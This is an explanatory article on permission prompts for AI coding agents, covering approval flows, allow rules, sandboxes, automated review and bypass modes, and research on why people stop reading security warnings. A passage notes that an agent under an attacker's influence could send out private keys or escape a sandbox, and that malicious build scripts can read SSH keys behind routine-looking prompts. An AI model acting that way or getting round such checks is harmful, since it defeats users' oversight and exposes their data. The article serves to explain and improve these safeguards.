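# Permission prompts and why people stop reading them, from security warnings to coding agents

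## How computers and coding agents ask for permission

A permission prompt is a request that pauses a program until the user allows or refuses a named action. Windows shows one before an installer changes system files, and a phone shows one before an app first uses the camera. A coding agent, an AI system that does programming work by editing files and running commands itself, shows one before it runs a command. The purpose is much the same in all three cases, which is to find out whether the user wants the action. Often only the user knows, for example, that a folder about to be deleted holds the only copy of something.

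A security warning tells a person that something may be dangerous, and the person can heed or dismiss it. A browser shows one when it cannot verify a website's identity. A warning usually interrupts something the person started, whereas a permission prompt tends to concern something the program is about to do. A warning also appears because the software has found a sign of trouble, while a prompt appears because the action belongs to a class that could do harm, though most actions in that class are harmless. Someone who has approved forty prompts has therefore probably been right every time. These differences matter when a finding about warnings is applied to prompts, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) do in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* when they compare developers approving an agent's actions to web users clicking through browser warnings.

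A permission prompt leaves the judgement to the person who answers it, and the program receives the same signal whether that person approves after a minute's thought or by reflex. The protection therefore depends on how carefully people read the prompts. The approval rate, the share of prompts that people allow, cannot show whether they read them. The catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses, comes much closer to measuring protection, but computing it requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

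Permission prompts are a standard safeguard for AI agents. Wang and colleagues examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent was working.

### One failing test, followed through an agent

A coding agent consists mainly of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, an ordinary program that acts on that text (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The model cannot access files directly. It outputs a structured request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Some tools do one job, such as reading or editing a file, while the shell tool can run any command. The harness returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. A session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

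Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Manual mode, where the agent asks before most actions. The model first proposes to read the test file. Reading inside the project needs no approval, so the harness reads the file. Next, the model proposes to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests.

The harness now checks the proposed command in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents for developers who build on Claude Code. It first runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or an employer has attached and that can block the action outright. It then checks deny rules, which also block the action, and ask rules, which force a prompt. Next, the permission mode may approve the action. If it doesn't, the harness looks for an allow rule, a saved instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt.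 If none of these settles whether the action can run, the decision goes to the person. A new project has no rule about `npm test`, so the developer gets a prompt.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces this very prompt. Under the heading "Bash command" (Bash is the shell) stand a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, and a line stating that the command requires approval. The developer has four answers:

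- **Yes** runs the command this once.
- **Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test \*** runs it and saves an allow rule. The asterisk stands for any arguments, and the rule holds for every later session in the same code repository.
- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** runs it and hands later decisions to a second AI model. Some prompts lack this option.
- **No** blocks the command and stops the agent's turn. If the developer attaches a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and carries on.

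Suppose the developer chooses the second answer. The test fails on a date format, and the model proposes an edit to a source file, which triggers another prompt. For this edit prompt, "don't ask again" lasts only until the session ends. The model then proposes `npm test` again, and the command runs without a prompt because it matches the new rule. This small repair required two prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that a larger job, such as restructuring a login module, can trigger dozens.

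Even a developer who reads each prompt carefully can approve something harmful, because the prompt shows a command but not what the command will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files specify, and the agent may have just edited those files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in the Rust language. If one of the project's outside components is malicious, its build script can read the developer's SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines, while the prompt shows a routine build command.

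Other agents offer similar choices. Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services, offers Allow, Always allow, Deny and Always deny. Kiro's *Permissions* explains that a developer who saves a rule from a prompt also chooses how broadly it applies. For `git stash pop`, a command that restores work set aside earlier, the command-line version lets the rule cover that exact command, any command beginning with `git stash`, or any command beginning with `git`. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

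How often an agent asks for permission depends on the harness as much as on the task. Under its usual settings, Codex could repair the same test without a prompt, because it edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder and asks only before doing anything beyond that. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked by default before the agent's editing tools changed a project file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

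### Ways to be asked less

Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the settings to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Allow rules, automated review and bypass mode all change when it must ask. A sandbox limits what it can touch, which makes many prompts unnecessary.

Allow rules are the mildest step, but it is easy to misjudge how much they permit. A rule for `npm test` approves one routine command, while a rule for `python*` lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, which is close to letting it run anything. Claude Code ignores such broad rules when a second model is reviewing actions. Allow rules also work by matching the text of a command. Kiro splits chained commands and checks each piece, so a rule for the tests does not also approve an unrelated command added after them. But parsing a command does not reveal its effects. Zhong and colleagues point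 out that a filter against `rm`, the standard delete command, does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that it has to limit both, because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys over an open network or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox. Within those limits, the agent works without asking for permission. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the approval policy as a separate control that sets when Codex must stop and ask before going outside the sandbox.

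Sandboxes also cause prompts, however. Some test suites and builds fail inside them, and the harness then prompts the user to approve running the command again outside. Zhong and colleagues think these repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent with permission to write to a project can wreck that project.

Under automated review, a second AI model decides in the user's place whether an action may run. Kiro's version approves what it judges safe, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks the user when unsure. In Codex, automated review changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists automated review as the default for new Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

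Bypass mode means that the agent runs its actions with no approval by a person or a second model. Its popular name is "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". Each maker has its own label for it, and the labels for automated review sound confusingly alike. In the makers' documentation from the second half of 2026 they are:

| Coding agent | Automated review | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | auto mode | `bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
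| Codex | Approve for me, also called Auto-review | Full access, or the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, short form `--yolo` |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Run Everything |
| Kiro | Approve for me | `--trust-all-tools` |

The Codex names come from OpenAI's *Permission modes* and command reference, the latter of which restricts the flag to environments that the user has secured by other means. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review for most people and describes Run Everything as an option for those who want no prompts and accept the risk. Kiro's *CLI commands* still listed `--trust-all-tools` in November 2026. Docker's *YOLO Mode* gives `--yolo` for Google's Gemini CLI and `--allow-all` for GitHub's Copilot CLI.

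The same Docker article names `--full-auto` as a Codex equivalent, but OpenAI has since removed that flag, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*. The flag was also milder than Full access, because it dropped the approval step but kept the sandbox. Users can still get that combination by setting the two controls separately. Running an agent without approvals can therefore expose a whole laptop, only one project folder, or a container that is deleted when the job ends, and a count of people in bypass mode includes all three cases.

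Bypass mode leaves some checks in place. In Claude Code, deny rules still block actions, ask rules still trigger prompts, and a command that would delete the home directory still triggers one unless the user has turned that off as well. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. The first time someone starts an interactive session in it, they see a dialog with a request to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. This dialog is a security warning in the sense given above, and it does not appear again after the user accepts it.

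People use "auto-approve" for both automated review and bypass mode, which makes surveys and incident reports hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues label cases "auto-approved" when the user had turned prompts off. OpenAI says Auto-review auto-approves certain kinds of requests, although a model examines each of them first. Kiro distinguishes between the two in its own product. Approve for me can still block an action or ask the user, while `--trust-all-tools` allows everything that the user's rules do not deny.

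### The claim in three links

The usual explanation for why people choose a setting with "dangerously" in its name is over-asking, meaning that the agent asks for approval so often that most requests are not worth the time it takes to read them. According to this explanation, the makers caused the problem and could fix it by having the agent ask less often. The explanation combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

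The first link is that frequent prompts reduce attention. Anthropic warns in its sandboxing documentation that repeatedly clicking "approve" can make users less attentive to what they are approving, which is commonly called approval fatigue. One possible mechanism is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. But a developer may also skim from the first prompt, sensibly assuming that a request to run the tests is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Because a high approval rate is consistent with both explanations, evidence for the link has to show attention falling as prompts accumulate.

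Zhong and colleagues present it as a finding that frequent prompts make people switch prompts off: "Excessive, uninformative approval prompts drive users to always allow." They base this on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which leave out developers who faced just as many prompts, kept them on and had nothing to report. Anthropic cites the company Gusto, which adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. But people might also switch prompts off for reasons that halving the number of prompts would not address. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight needs to avoid prompts altogether, because a single one stops the job until morning. Someone working in a disposable container may have nothing there to protect.

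The third link is that switching prompts off causes harm that fewer, better prompts would have prevented. The comparison has to be with better prompts because, if the first link is true, the existing ones were catching little, and a developer who turns them off loses little protection. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, two of them dangerous, and asks about every one. If its tired user refuses a dangerous action one time in ten, the prompts stop an average of 0.2 dangerous actions, and bypass mode loses only that protection. If the agent instead asks about only ten actions, including one of the two dangerous ones, and a less tired user refuses that one eight times in ten, the prompts stop an average of 0.8.

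The gain is lost if the ten questions cover neither dangerous action, or if the text of the prompt obscures the danger. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system meant to avoid both problems. It lets `cargo build` run without a prompt, but when the build script tries to open the SSH key, it shows the user a prompt that names the file.

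## Theories of why people stop reading prompts or switch them off

Developers who approve prompts without reading them may have stopped noticing them (habituation) or may have decided that reading them is a waste of time (reasoned neglect). Developers who turn prompts off might have either of those reasons, or might want the agent to keep working while they are away. All three reasons can apply to the same person on the same day, but they call for different remedies. For example, a redesigned prompt may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing prompts, but it doesn't help someone who wants the agent to work unattended.

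### Habituation

People can fall asleep beside a ticking clock because of habituation, in which the nervous system learns to filter out a repeated, meaningless sound. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, note that researchers have long agreed on nine or ten regularities of habituation but still disagree about what explains them. Several of these regularities apply readily to prompts. The response fades faster when the stimulus is weaker or more frequent, and after several rounds of fading and recovery. It recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while.

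Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that the response to a repeated stimulus depends on two processes that develop independently in the nervous system, habituation, which lowers the response, and sensitization, which raises it. According to Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, this dual-process theory is based on recordings from the spinal cords of cats, where some neurons responded less with each repetition while others at first responded more. Sensitization depends on arousal, so the reaction to an alarming stimulus may be stronger the second time before it declines.

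The idea that people carry a mental model of a repeated stimulus comes from a different theory, Sokolov's comparator theory, which holds that the brain compares each new stimulus with a stored model of earlier ones. Attention increases if the two differ and is suppressed if they match. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to warnings, although it presents it as part of dual-process theory. The first warning creates the model. When another appears, the user unconsciously compares it with the model and, if the two are similar, gives the new warning less attention and relies on the memory instead. A coding agent's prompts seem well suited to produce this effect, because a request to run the tests and a request to delete a folder can share the same frame, layout and buttons, and differ in a single line of text.

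Because the model is a memory, it fades. After a day without warnings, the next warning matches the model less well, so some attention should return. Each day of exposure also strengthens the model, which should make the overnight recovery smaller. Vance and colleagues found that attention did partly recover, and that the recovery shrank over a working week when measured by eye movements but not by brain scans. A developer who habituates in this way would read prompts most carefully at the start of the day.

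The theory also implies that people will notice a prompt with a new look, because it does not match earlier ones. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next, are based on this idea. They slowed habituation in the laboratory and in a field experiment. Vance and colleagues also expected attention to recover more overnight for changing warnings than for fixed ones, but none of their three measures showed this. A different stimulus can revive a faded response to the original one, but according to the standard list of habituation's regularities, it does so less each time it recurs.

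Showing a prompt in a new setting may have a similar effect to changing its look. The psychologist Allan Wagner proposed that people come to associate a repeated stimulus with the place where they meet it, so that the place prepares them to ignore it. Someone who sleeps through a ticking clock in the bedroom may then lie awake when the same clock is in the living room. If that holds for prompts, a developer who moves from a terminal to an unfamiliar editor might start noticing them again. But the evidence in humans is thin. Dissegna and colleagues cite experiments on visual distraction that support the idea and measurements of skin conductance that do not.

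Habituation to one message also spreads to others that look like it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, had people dismiss fourteen routine notifications and then showed them a security warning for the first time. They clicked through it more often than people who had seen no notifications, but only if the warning resembled the notifications. A later paper with the same title (2025) adds that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart, and that making them look different or require different responses reduces the effect. An agent's trivial prompts could therefore make people pay less attention to its one serious prompt, as could dialogs from other programs, which the agent's maker doesn't control.

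All of this can happen without people noticing, so Vance and colleagues consider self-reports useless for measuring it. A developer who sincerely says "I read every prompt" may be wrong.

Habituation explains why people stop reading prompts much better than it explains why they turn on bypass mode. Someone who barely notices the prompts any more has, if anything, less reason to switch them off. Irritation seems a likelier motive, and a developer who grows more irritated with each prompt is showing something closer to sensitization than habituation.

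### Tiredness and habit

The scientific definition of habituation excludes declines in response caused by sensory or muscular fatigue, although the term "approval fatigue" suggests that people are tired. Rest helps with both, so improvement after a night's sleep can't show whether someone was habituated or tired. Testing the person with something unfamiliar can, because a habituated person will respond to it normally, while a tired person will still respond sluggishly.

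In the 2019 notification experiment, Vance and colleagues tested for tiredness by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security warning. Participants responded to the duck about as quickly after fourteen notifications as when they saw it first, so tiredness probably did not cause the change in how people handled the warnings. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar check with brain scans, in which new images still drew a stronger response than repeated ones. Vance and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their participants may have become absorbed in the task, or may have learned where to click and when. Both experiments were also short, and a developer at the end of a ten-hour day may well be tired as well as habituated.

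A habit is a learned sequence of acts that serves a goal and that a cue triggers automatically. Vance and colleagues place habituation at the attention stage and habit at the action stage. For a developer, the cue is the permission prompt, the act is pressing Enter, and the reward is that the agent continues working. A habit can persist even when the person is still paying attention, as when someone reads a dangerous command properly half a second after approving it. A weekend away would presumably do little to undo the habit, and a red background might not either. Moving the approve button or making the user type a word would interrupt it directly.

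### Reasoned neglect

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users were right to reject most security advice, because following it burdened them more than the attacks did. Security experts often called users lazy for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings, but Herley's explanation assumes neither laziness nor a failure of attention.

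If a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack each year and each victim suffers harm *H*, advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *H* per user per year. If the effort of following it outweighs that benefit, the advice does more harm than good. Everyone has to make the effort every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit, so advice about rare attacks is worth following only if it takes very little effort. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up, even advice that prevents it completely is worth at most 0.98 seconds of each user's time a day.

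Herley estimated that 0.37% of people a year fall victim to phishing, in which a fake website tricks them into giving away passwords. If each victim loses ten hours, the expected loss is 2.22 minutes per person a year, so a precaution can save time overall only if it takes less than about 0.36 seconds a day. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the expected loss.

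Herley argues that security experts missed this because they thought about the worst case while users responded to the average one. A browser shows a certificate error when it cannot verify a site's identity. At worst, ignoring the error lets a criminal intercept the connection and steal money, but usually nothing happens. Herley found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and treated practically all of them as false alarms.

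The figures are from 2009 and concern web users, but the same inequality could justify a developer in approving routine requests unread.

Habituation and reasoned neglect overlap. *Habituation as optimal filtering* treats habituation as a sensible response to harmless repetition. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when something touches it, which interferes with photosynthesis, but in the rain it reopens them while the drops are still falling. The plant learns to ignore a harmless stimulus without reasoning, and a developer could likewise arrive at a reasonable level of attention without thinking about it. The two explanations predict different behavior when the stakes change but the prompt looks the same. Someone who is weighing the risk against the effort of reading will start to read prompts once they learn that the agent now has access to a live database, whereas someone who has habituated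 may continue to ignore them.

### When reading a prompt pays

An invented example shows how the calculation works for a coding agent. A developer gets 200 prompts a day, and reading each one properly takes 8 seconds, or about 27 minutes a day in total. One prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one arrives every ten days on average, and approving it leads to two hours of repair work. If the developer catches every dangerous prompt by reading and none otherwise, reading saves an average of 12 minutes of repair work a day, less than half the time it takes.

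Now suppose the agent asks only 20 times a day, but the dangerous requests are still among the ones it asks about. Reading takes under 3 minutes and still saves 12, so it pays. Much depends on the size of the loss:

| Cost of one missed danger | Time saved by reading, per day | 200 prompts (27 minutes to read) | 20 prompts with the same danger (under 3 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | Does not pay | Does not pay |
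| 2 hours | 12 minutes | Does not pay | Pays |
| 8 hours | 48 minutes | Pays | Pays |
| 40 hours | 4 hours | Pays | Pays |

With 200 prompts, reading them saves time overall only if missing a danger would lose the user more than about four and a half hours. With 20 prompts, the threshold is about 27 minutes. Both thresholds double if the user catches only half of the dangers, which is quite possible when a command looks harmless in the prompt but its effects aren't shown.

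The improvement comes from the rise in danger per prompt, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. Fewer prompts would not be enough by themselves. If the agent dropped nine prompts in ten at random, reading the remaining 20 would take under 3 minutes and save only 1.2 minutes, so a developer who reasons in this way would still ignore them. Habituation theory, by contrast, predicts that even a random cut should help, because a less frequent stimulus should hold attention better whatever it contains.

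The same arithmetic can lead people to turn on bypass mode. Dismissing a prompt without reading it still takes perhaps 2 seconds, which adds up to nearly 7 minutes a day and provides no protection, so someone who has decided that prompts aren't worth reading has little reason to keep them.

One objection is that the person who answers the prompt may not be the one who suffers. Herley's own argument relies on this in places. American banks covered almost all losses from online fraud, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, so users had little to gain from being careful. Herley's time estimates do not depend on who bears the losses, because they count the victim's own hours, but with coding agents the division of losses could easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose a missed danger wastes 40 hours in total, of which the developer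 loses two and the employer and its customers lose the rest. Reading the prompts saves the developer 12 minutes a day but takes 27, so it makes sense for the developer to click through. This is still bad for the company, because reading would save everyone together four hours a day.

The other main objection is that people misjudge rare losses, partly because they learn so little about them from experience. In the example, about three in five developers would see no dangerous prompts in a five-day week of 1,000 prompts. If instead only 1 prompt in 200,000 is dangerous but approving one means losing 200 hours, the expected loss is still 12 minutes a day, yet about four in five developers would see no dangerous prompts in a working year of 220 days. Those who do approve something harmful may never find out, since a program that copies a private key leaves the project looking the same. Developers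 who learn from experience would therefore tend to conclude that the prompts are pointless, though one who has just lost a week's work might overestimate the danger for months.

Herley stresses that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed, and takes users' behavior as evidence that security advice demands too much effort. But users don't have that data either, which weakens the claim that they *reason*. The calculation can show that ignoring a warning was unlikely to do much harm without showing that anyone weighed the risk.

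An experiment can test whether people make sensible security choices when they know the risks and the effort involved. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, set up a simulated bank account, told participants the risk that someone would break into it, and let them choose whether to use two-factor authentication, which adds a step at login. Real money depended on the choice. The risk isn't stated in a coding agent's prompt, so a developer has to guess it.

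### Work with nobody watching

The calculation so far assumes that someone is there to answer. In an overnight job, a prompt that appears at 11:20 p.m. and waits until 9 the next morning takes 8 seconds to read but delays the job by nearly ten hours, even if the developer is attentive and the question is a good one.

Reducing the number of prompts may therefore satisfy a developer at the desk but leave an absent one with almost the same reason to use bypass mode. In another invented example, a job consists of 200 actions, each with the same independent chance of triggering a prompt. Cutting that chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 reduces the number of prompts from about 20 to about 2, which removes nine-tenths of the reading for someone at the desk. But if the job runs overnight, it still has only a 13% chance of finishing without a prompt. That rises to 82% when each action has a 1 in 1,000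 chance of triggering a prompt, and to 98% at 1 in 10,000.

Less extreme cases work the same way. Someone who goes to lunch or has five agents running at once may leave a prompt unanswered for half an hour. The delay then makes each prompt a burden, no matter how much attention it takes to read.

A developer who is away needs an agent that doesn't wait for answers, but the agent can still have checks. Automated review would work if it rarely had to ask the user. So would a sandbox in which the job can finish, or an agent that treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal and moves on to another task. If people use bypass mode mainly so that agents can work unattended, many will probably stop using it once these options are good enough. If they use it because the checks seem worthless, a setting that occasionally blocks something will appeal to them less.

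When people turn on bypass mode is another clue to why they do it. People who want the agent to work unattended would probably turn it on at the start of a long job, possibly before seeing any prompts that day, while those driven to it by too many prompts would probably do so partway through, after a run of them. Wanting unattended work also involves a deliberate plan, which developers can report, so their stated reasons are better evidence for this motive than for habituation.

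### What each explanation predicts

Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation applies. The predictions about bypass mode are inferences, since habituation theory concerns responses to stimuli and Herley wrote about security advice. "Higher stakes" means that a mistake would do more harm but the prompt looks the same, and "fewer prompts" means that the number of prompts falls substantially but not to zero.

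| Change | Outcome | Habituation | Reasoned neglect | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night's rest | Attention | Recovers partly, probably less each day | No change | No change |
| | Use of bypass mode | No direct effect | No change | No change |
| A new appearance | Attention | Rises, then fades as the new look becomes familiar | No change, unless it makes danger quicker to spot | No change |
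| | Use of bypass mode | No direct effect | No change, with the same exception | No change |
| Higher stakes | Attention | No change | Rises if the user knows about the loss and bears it | No change |
| | Use of bypass mode | No direct effect | Falls on the same conditions | Falls somewhat, or moves to isolated environments |
| Fewer prompts | Attention | Rises, whichever prompts disappear | Rises only if the remaining prompts carry more danger each | No change |
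| | Use of bypass mode | No direct effect | Falls only if the remaining prompts become worth reading | Hardly falls until prompts are very rare |

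## Experiments on repeated security warnings

Habituation theory predicts that people will read the twentieth prompt less carefully than the first. To test this, an experimenter has to control how many messages people see before the one that matters.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to produce habituation from scratch. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to answer the same pop-up dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. The 872 who finished earned 50 cents each. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text in the dialog counted how many times the person had dismissed it. Then, without notice, the "no" button started working and the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." Among people who saw the ordinary version of the dialog,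 14% pressed "no" the first time the new text appeared.

These results do not establish that repetition made the other 86% inattentive, because everyone had answered at least 20 dialogs before the text changed, so there was no fresh group to compare them with. People also had good reason to ignore the text, since the count did not affect the answer and the instructions encouraged speed. One comparison does suggest that habituation had gone about as far as it could. Of the people who saw the ordinary dialog 22 times before the change, 13% noticed the change at once, compared with 14% of those who kept answering for two and a half minutes and saw the ordinary dialog many more times.

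### Adding a fresh group

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues changed a dialog's text after participants had answered one, three or twenty dialogs, or had spent 150 seconds answering them. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell by a factor of three as exposure increased.

In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues reran part of this experiment with the original software and 570 new participants, and printed the 2014 counts next to their own. The percentages below, calculated from those counts, show how many people pressed "no" the first time they could. In the "swipe" version, people had to move the mouse across the line of text before "yes" would work.

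| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary dialog, 2014 | Ordinary dialog, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

With the ordinary dialog, responses fell by roughly half in both experiments when people saw twenty dialogs instead of one. The threefold fall in 2014 presumably includes the 150-second group, which Busse and colleagues left out. People also sped up. In the 2019 experiment, people who saw only one routine dialog spent a median of 9.3 seconds on it, while those who saw twenty spent a median of 2.0 seconds on the last one, although some of the difference must come from learning how the task worked.

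After a single routine dialog, 53% of people in 2014 and 72% in 2019 already missed an instruction that would have let them finish early (top row of the table). Repetition made inattention worse but didn't cause most of it, which limits how much over-asking can explain.

In another experiment in the 2013 paper, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found the same thing with a dialog much closer to a coding agent's prompt. They had people try out online games, one of which requested extra permissions. When the game requested permission to store a website cookie, 47 of 82 people who saw the ordinary dialog granted it. When it requested access to all files and folders on the computer, 41 of 81 did, and 34 of those 41 could not identify afterwards what they had agreed to. Each participant saw the dialog only once. They had been clicking through other dialogs for years, so habituation may still be part of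 the explanation, but if so, an agent's maker can't undo it just by having the agent prompt less often.

The swipe results are less encouraging than they looked in 2014. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that two designs that forced people to interact with the text, by swiping or retyping, resisted habituation. In the replication, swiping still beat the ordinary dialog at every level of exposure, but its success rate fell from 55% to 37%. Nearly three-quarters of those who retyped the text in 2013 noticed the change at once, but participants found retyping annoying. Having to retype every shell command would give developers another reason to turn on bypass mode.

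### Putting money at stake

Missing the new text in these experiments meant only a few more minutes of clicking. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 1,236 people, in which some participants could lose money by being careless. Each dialog stood in front of an inspirational quotation and named whoever had signed it. The instructions were to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly opened, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum if they opened one from an unknown signer. (Everyone could collect the full bonus in the end, but nobody knew that at the time.)

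The rate of careless choices was 16 percentage points higher among people who began with twenty routine dialogs than among people who began with one. A bonus of 2.5 cents a message lowered the rate by 12 points, and a bonus of 10 cents lowered it by 14. The effect of repetition fits habituation, and the effect of the bonus fits reasoned neglect.

However, the 16 points don't measure the effect of repetition alone. People who began with twenty routine dialogs also saw unknown signers much less often throughout the experiment, because the researchers kept the share of bad messages roughly constant for each group. People may miss rare dangers more easily even if they haven't habituated. Answering the dialogs was also the participants' main task, whereas developers answer prompts while working on something else.

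People also seem to have learned something from losing money. Those who lost more the first time they were caught behaved slightly better afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.13.

### Scans and eye movements

Researchers can't tell from a click whether someone looked at the warning first. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, to measure people's brain activity as warnings repeated. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and continued to fall after that. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) tracked eye movements instead and found that people looked over a warning less thoroughly after only a few exposures. In both studies, attention declined less when the warning changed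 its appearance.

If most of the drop in brain activity occurs at the second showing, asking less often may do little for attention. A user whose agent cuts its prompts from 200 a day to 20 would still be far past the steepest part of the decline. The pop-up experiments are more encouraging, because the share of people who noticed the change fell only moderately between one dialog and three and was still falling between three and twenty. Behavior evidently declines more gradually than brain activity.

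Both of Anderson's studies took place in single sessions. To see what happens over a working week, Vance and colleagues put 15 people in a scanner at the same time each day for five days and recorded their eye movements. Each session included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that appeared in four versions. Participants saw each warning four times a day. The four versions added a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom effect. These changes had held attention best among twelve variations tested earlier. Ordinary software screenshots brought the daily total to 260 images. Participants looked at each image for three seconds and rated how severe its content was.

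On the first day, people's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points in a warning. By the fifth day, the average was 7.4. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repeat, or roughly 0.75 over four showings. About half of that drop was recovered overnight. The brain scans also showed recovery at the start of days two, three and four, but no statistically significant recovery on day five. Within a session, attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than attention to the fixed ones, and the changing warnings kept an advantage through the week.

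*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report of the same experiment, concluded that the root cause of habituation is an automatic brain response rather than willful carelessness. The scans support this explanation of why people look less, but they can't show that looking less leads to worse decisions, because the participants had no decisions to make. As Vance and colleagues pointed out in 2018, someone might glance at a familiar warning, recognize it and correctly refuse.

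In a later scanner study from the same research group, Kirwan and colleagues showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screenshots six times each. The warnings produced a stronger response than the screenshots in some brain regions, including one associated with the anticipation of bad events. But the response to both kinds of image weakened at a similar rate in those regions, and it was still weakening at the sixth showing. Activity rose in parts of the brain associated with mind-wandering. People apparently pay more attention to alarming messages at first but lose it just as quickly, so there is little reason to expect their attention to a routine permission prompt to fade more slowly than their attention to a warning.

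### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues studied people's decisions in a second experiment, which resembles a developer's situation more closely than the other studies here. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to visit it every weekday for three weeks, install three of the ten apps in that day's category on their own phones, and rank them. The students believed the store was unconnected to the researchers. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested, and the student could accept or cancel. The researchers call these messages warnings, but they work as permission prompts.

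Students were not to install any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting, and the instructions said they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The experiment measured how often they refused an app that requested a forbidden permission.

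The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 messages a day. The message always looked the same for 55 of them and changed in appearance each time for the other 47. The changing messages used 16 designs over the three weeks, half of them animated.

| Message design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
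| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |
| Both groups together | 87% | 64% |

Each message a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7% if the design stayed the same and 1.2% if it changed. After a day or more without messages, the odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high as without such a break, although the statistical evidence for this increase is much weaker than for the decline.

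This is strong evidence for the first link, that frequent prompts reduce attention, partly because the conditions favored careful reading. Students saw fewer than five messages a day and knew which four phrases to look for. About 37% of the messages contained one of them, so reading was worthwhile. A developer may see dozens of prompts a day, few of them dangerous, and has no list of phrases that identify the dangerous ones.

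But the decline could also be a "crying wolf" effect. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real and stopped caring. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw changing messages had the same harmless experience and still refused most risky apps. That is a good argument that crying wolf didn't cause the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, because both groups had the same opportunity to learn that nothing would happen. But it doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among students who saw changing messages. That fall could reflect slower habituation, a growing belief that the apps were harmless, or boredom with the study.

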